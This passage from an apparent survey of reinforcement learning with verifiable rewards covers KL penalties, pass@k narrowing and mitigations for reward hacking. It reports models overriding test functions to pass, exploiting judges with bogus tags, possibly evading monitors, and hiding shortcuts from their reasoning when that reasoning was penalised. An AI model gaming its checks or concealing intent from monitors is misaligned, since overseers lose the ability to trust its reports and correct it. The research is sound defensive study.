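| *UloRL*, July 2025 | 0 | – | Follows DAPO |
| *GLM-4.5*, August 2025 | 0 | – | None |
| *SPELL*, September 2025 | 0 | – | Exploration and faster convergence |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | Varies by domain | Corrected K3 | Domains need different strengths |
| *Olmo 3*, December 2025 | 0 | – | Less restricted updates |
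| *GLM-5*, February 2026 | 0 | – | Faster improvement |
| *Aryabhata 2*, May 2026 | 0 | – | The reference model did not fit in memory |

Few of these reasons are based on a published comparison. Several teams cite earlier papers to justify dropping the penalty, so the number of recipes without it overstates the independent evidence against it.

### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

A model can become more accurate on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Researchers check for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its average pass@1 is 5% and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. If training makes it always solve the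 first problem and never solve the second, average pass@1 rises to 50% but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found this pattern across several model families, algorithms and kinds of task. The trained models did better than their base models when $k$ was small, but worse when it was large. The base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

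This loss would not occur at the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective. With a binary reward, the optimal policy has a higher pass rate than the reference model on every prompt that the reference model sometimes passes, so pass@k rises for every $k$. The loss must come from training falling short of that optimum. One likely cause is that successes on hard prompts seldom appear in the training data. At a pass rate of 1%, only 8% of groups of eight responses contain a success, while updates on other prompts keep changing the shared parameters.

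*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies most directly to Yue and colleagues. It tracks the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

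The second result is more convincing than the first. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts even without training. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems. This selection effect cannot explain a higher score on a whole benchmark.

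*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and grew steadily stronger, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. This evidence is indirect, because new features don't show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tries to prevent these losses by protecting prompts that the base model rarely solves, and finds that most of its method's advantage comes from preserving the ability to solve them. It recommends that developers report how many problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of problems, can enable a model to solve problems that its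 base model could not.

*GLM-4.5* had already described a curriculum based on difficulty. After a small test model had learned from moderately hard problems, it was trained on problems that it failed in all eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Its accuracy on the AIME kept rising, whereas a model that stayed on the moderate problems stopped improving. The first model could already solve the harder problems occasionally, so this result shows how much a model can gain from making rare successes common.

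The dispute narrowed between 2025 and late 2026. There is good evidence that the same training run can make a model start solving some problems and stop solving others, and that the choice of prompts affects the balance. Researchers still disagree about whether the gains are new abilities. *AGPO* (2026), for example, takes it as established that RLVR only amplifies correct solutions the base model could already produce. Sampling alone may never resolve this, because no finite number of failed samples can distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one.

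### Can a KL penalty preserve variety?

A model can also lose variety among its correct answers. In a 2025 paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argued that a KL penalty does not remedy this, even though it pulls the policy towards the reference model's mix of responses. Mode collapse means that a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of response.

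The KL-penalized objective can itself reduce the variety of responses. At its exact optimum, equally rewarded responses keep the proportions they had under the reference model, so the penalty preserves existing variety but adds none. A method that was 1,000 times rarer than another stays that rare. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small $\beta$ can remove much of the existing variety. At $\beta = 0.005$, a reward difference of 0.05, perhaps from a length penalty, multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

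*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. This seems to contradict the earlier claim, but the two use different standards for collapse. A response with a probability of $10^{-20}$ meets the proof's standard, but a user who samples 256 times will almost certainly never see it.

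*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward. On this view, a KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that rare successes earn more and probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. This could be dangerous with an imperfect verifier. If the policy initially gave a correct answer 99 times as often as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, equal rewards would eventually make the two equally common.

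Teams that drop the penalty usually keep the model's outputs varied in other ways. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit. Once the average reward levels off, the developers of GLM-4.5 raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. They choose the highest temperature that lowers validation performance by no more than 1%.

The Skywork team added an entropy bonus to the objective, but a fixed coefficient was hard to choose. In one test, entropy collapsed with a coefficient of 0.0001 and rose out of control with 0.0005. So they adjusted the coefficient during training, raising it when entropy fell below a target of 0.2 and lowering it when entropy rose above that. This prevented the collapse and improved test scores, though entropy remained unstable when they used each batch for many updates.

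## What limits exploitation besides a KL penalty?

Some other measures against reward hacking, like a KL penalty, use only the policy and the verifier's outputs. Others give training new information about which responses are correct, through stricter tests, audits of accepted responses, or a monitor that looks for cheating.

### Steering training away from sharp peaks

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the objective's gradient. The policy can move any distance from its starting point, but training favours flat regions, where small changes to the policy hardly change the reward.

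The argument for flat regions is that sharp peaks often come from errors in the reward. Suppose two responses differ only in formatting, and a judge gives one 5 points and the other 1. If similar responses are of similar quality, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak is more likely to produce such pairs.

The paper proves a version of this for policies that choose points in a continuous space, but language models choose among separate tokens. It also acknowledges that the assumption about similar responses may fail for reasoning tasks, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

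Computing the gradient of the penalty exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of the training loss, which is the negative of the expected reward. The update with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[g(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{g(\theta + \varepsilon g(\theta)) - g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}\right].$$

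Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, its gradient is 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The second gradient is measured 0.02 away. The fraction equals 20 if the second gradient is 2.2, which means the surface is sharply curved, but only 1 if it is 2.01, which means the surface is nearly flat. The method computes both gradients from the same responses, so it adds little time. In one mathematics experiment, it lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

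The researchers compared the two penalties on GSM8K, using either a rule or a small language model as the verifier. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Penalty | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

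Reward hacking is clearest in the last column, where the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without a penalty. In the runs with a judge, policies without a penalty learned to exploit the judge with superfluous brackets and invented tags. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and the gradient penalty did even better. With a learned reward model, responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference responses 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 44.2% with no penalty.

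The gains with rule-based rewards are weaker evidence about hacking. The paper counts a policy as hacking when it concentrates on the format reward or on easy problems, but a policy can do either without the verifier accepting a wrong answer.

Gradient regularisation does not protect against a reward that is flat but wrong. The researchers warn that it could cause hacking in that case, although they did not observe this. An exploit that works on every problem, however the policy words it, may well produce this kind of reward. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues with a small neural policy, accepted errors became more common under gradient regularisation, as they did with no correction.

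### What the training record cannot reveal

In the runs with a judge, the size of the gradient rose as hacking began, so it might serve as an alarm. But Moya and colleagues prove that no alarm based only on the training record can be reliable for every task, even if that record contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every program that passes the tests is correct. In the other, some of those programs fail on inputs that the tests omit. Both worlds have the same verifier, starting policy and random choices, and correctness affects the training record only through the verifier's verdicts. By induction, the two records are identical at every step. An alarm computed from the record therefore sounds in both worlds, which is a false alarm in the first, or in neither, which misses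 the errors in the second.

Knowing that the verifier accepts some wrong responses doesn't show which ones they are. Any accepted response could be correct in one world and wrong in another, even if both worlds contain accepted errors and have the same record. Any method that labels responses from the record must therefore mislabel that response at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The researchers derive their limit on what a KL penalty can guarantee by swapping worlds in a similar way.

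These results rule out guarantees, but methods without guarantees can still be useful. Someone who reads a program can exclude many of the possible worlds if they know what the task requires, though that knowledge comes from outside the record.

### Repairing the verifier

The most direct way to add information to the reward is to make the verifier stricter. *Steering RL Training* (Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt names the function that will run the tests. In one version of the environment, the model can define a function with that name, and the training code runs it in place of the real tests. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO, it cheated in about 79%, and in another 14% it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. When the researchers closed the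 loophole before training, the cheating rate stayed at about 0%.

Most verifiers have more flaws than a developer can fix, so the order of fixes matters. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, removing the error shared by all prompts led to accuracy up to 38 percentage points higher than removing the same number of separate errors.

That 38-point gap has a 95% interval of 22 to 55. Sharing parameters does not explain all of it, because the two kinds of error also had different probabilities at the start. With separate parameters for each prompt, the gap was 6 points, so sharing seems to explain about 32 of the 38 points. At the lower learning rate, sharing seems to explain only 2 of the 8 points, which is too few to distinguish from zero.

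Li and colleagues recommend looking for accepted errors that the model already tends to make across prompts. Suppose a verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on 10 of 100 prompts, and the policy gives that answer a probability of 0.3 on those prompts and 0.01 on the other 90. Summed over all prompts, the answer's probability is 3.9, and the 10 prompts where it is accepted contribute 3 of that, or 77%. If the overall pass rate is 50%, the answer passes more often than average. Training then makes it more common if updates carry over equally between all prompts, even though the verifier accepts it on only a tenth of them. This error is therefore worth fixing early. They have tested this advice only in the multiplication experiment.

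### Adding penalties for known exploits

When a developer knows an exploit but cannot remove it, a composite reward can subtract a penalty for it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, apply this to multiple-choice medical questions. Their policies sometimes skipped the reasoning and put only the answer between the reasoning tags, or wrote the reasoning outside the tags. The total reward for a response is

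$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}.$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. A separate model measures how similar the reasoning is to phrases such as "the correct answer is", and $P_{\text{answer}}$ equals that similarity if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. The last term is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning.

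These weights reduce the exploit's reward but leave it positive. A correct answer with no real reasoning and a similarity of 0.8 still gets $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer gets 0.

The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same dataset and 200 from another. On the original dataset, Qwen2.5's violation rate was 5% with the composite reward and 23% without it, and Llama 3.2's was 6% with it and 11% without. On the other dataset, Qwen2.5's rate was 20% with the composite reward and 45% without it, but Llama 3.2 had a higher violation rate with it (36%, compared with 32% without) and lower accuracy.

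The samples are small. The researchers also measured violations with the same checks they used as penalties, so a policy that learned to reveal the answer in a phrase unlike those on the list would count as improved. Human raters strongly preferred the responses of the Llama model trained with the composite reward, but they compared them with the original model's, so their preference could come from any part of the training.

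### Auditing accepted responses

An audit establishes whether an accepted response is really correct, for instance by having an expert check it or by running a much larger test suite. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the direction of each update. Let $g$ be the gradient of the pass rate and $p_A$ the total probability of the accepted errors that the audits have found. Their projected audit correction adds

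$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_A - \frac{g \cdot \nabla p_A}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right)$$

to the ordinary update. The first part makes the audited errors less probable. The second removes any effect on how fast the pass rate is rising at that moment. If the verifier accepts every correct response, accepted responses consist only of correct ones and errors, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct responses.

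Suppose a policy has two parameters, $g = (1, 0)$, and the audits have found all the errors, with $\nabla p_A = (0.3, 0.4)$. The gradient for correct responses is then $g - \nabla p_A = (0.7, -0.4)$. Without the second part, the correction would be $-\lambda(0.3, 0.4)$, which would lower the probability of errors at a rate of $0.25\lambda$ and that of correct responses at a rate of $0.05\lambda$. With the second part, the correction is $\lambda(0, -0.4)$, which lowers the probability of errors at a rate of $0.16\lambda$ and raises that of correct responses at the same rate. The verifier's reward still raises the probability of errors at a rate of 0.3, so the net effect is a decrease only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.9.

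On the digit-replacement task, GRPO alone left the policy correct only 2.2% of the time. With the correction and audits of all accepted responses, the policy was correct 97.2% of the time. Auditing a random quarter of them still gave 95.2%.

Partial audits suit this task because copying the hint is the same exploit on every prompt, so auditing a few examples shows how to discourage copying on the others. Errors with many unrelated causes would probably need more audits. The theory also assumes that the audits are accurate and together cover every error the policy makes, although partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors resemble the others.

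### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ask which responses to audit when a strict check is impractical to run on all of them, and what reward to give a response that is caught cheating. If every accepted response in a GRPO group is caught cheating, giving them the same reward as failures makes all the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the policy.

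They instead give a caught cheat a reward as far below that of a failure as the reward for passing is above it. In their LeetCode experiments, passing earns 3.5 and failing earns 0.5, so a caught cheat earns −2.5. Suppose a group of 16 has four cheats and 12 failures. Before the audit, the mean reward is 1.25, and the advantages without standardisation are 2.25 for the cheats and −0.75 for the failures. After it, the mean is −0.25 and the advantages are −2.25 and 0.75, which exactly reverses the push towards cheating.

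The researchers audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted responses, because an undetected cheat has the largest advantage there. With standardised rewards and 16 responses per group, its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only accepted response, but 0.56 if it is one of 12 accepted responses. Auditing the group with only one also takes one check rather than 12.

They tested the method in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, starting from a policy that already cheated in about a quarter of its responses. All the audit methods in the table used the reward of −2.5 and could check a third of the accepted responses. The ranges cover three runs.

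| What the audits checked | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.4 |
| Single responses at random | 45.6–55.8 |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7 |
| Groups with the fewest accepted responses | Near 0 |

Targeted audits also needed only about half as many checks as either random method, because the number of accepted responses fell as cheating disappeared. But targeting failed when caught cheats received the same reward as failures, and the cheating rate ended at 46.4%. When caught cheats received a lower reward than failures, targeting still failed with a budget of a tenth of the accepted responses, but a fifth was enough.

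Random audits can work if the training code enlarges each correction to make up for unaudited cheats. In Countdown-Code, where passing earned 1.2, a caught cheat therefore received a reward of −5.94. Cheating fell below 1%, but accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with targeted audits. The researchers attribute the loss to the noise that random audits add to the updates. Auditing every accepted response avoids that noise and came within about two points of the targeted method, but it needed more than three times as many checks. Moya and colleagues also give each audited error more weight in their estimate when audits are rarer, and they warn that this makes the estimate noisy.

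Auditing may be harder in practice than in these two environments. The strict check took little compute, and the researchers treated it as free of errors. If it missed some kinds of cheating, training would push the policy towards them. The tests also used models of only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and they lasted 40 steps, which is too short to show whether cheating would return later.

### Monitors that change the reward

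A monitor checks every response for signs of cheating, usually less reliably than an audit. Wong and colleagues compared two uses of a monitor in their environment with the loophole open. One penalizes each flagged response by an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution. The other, screening, leaves flagged responses out of the update.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which the researchers cannot fully explain. Screening was less effective because it withholds the reward only for successful cheats. The policy could still earn rewards for correct solutions that also replaced the tests, so it replaced them more often as training went on.

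The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with screening but in only one with a penalty. However, the penalty also punishes honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake. At the same level of monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening solved a share of problems about 2.3 percentage points higher than those trained with a penalty.

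Overall accuracy did not predict whether a monitor would prevent cheating. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right about 80% of the time, and the penalty based on it eliminated cheating. Adding errors to the perfect monitor until it was 90% accurate led to an average cheating rate of 15%, because one of the three runs failed. A language-model judge was right only about half the time but caught 85–95% of cheats, and a penalty based on it still gave some protection.

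The penalty for caught cheats must be large enough to make up for the ones the monitor misses. If a correct solution earns $C$, the penalty is $P$, and the monitor catches a fraction $d$ of cheats, a cheat earns $C - dP$ on average. This is less than the 0 earned by an ordinary failure only if $P > C/d$. With $P = C$ and $d = 0.9$, cheating still earns $0.1C$. A penalty of $2C$, the size Li, Wang and colleagues use, makes cheating worse than failing if the monitor catches more than half of cheats. However, a larger penalty increases the harm from false alarms.

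Wong and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which is meant to stop the policy from carrying the exploit over to ordinary prompts. During training, they added an instruction that presented the exploit as acceptable, and they removed it afterwards. The method helped modestly, but results varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

If a monitor affects the reward, the policy can exploit the monitor too. In the runs where cheating took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training, while it changed little in the other runs. There were too few runs to show that the policies had learned to evade the monitors, but some responses suggested that they had.

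### The risk of penalising written reasoning

A monitor can also check the policy's written reasoning for plans to cheat. Penalizing the policy for what the monitor finds is risky, because the policy can avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues found that training against such a monitor can teach a policy to hide its intent while still cheating.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google saw a similar effect when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

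The KL penalty had a similar side effect in UK AISI's experiments, where it discouraged written plans to cheat more than the cheating itself. Developers can avoid this pressure by using the reasoning only to find exploits, then fixing the verifier so those exploits no longer earn reward.
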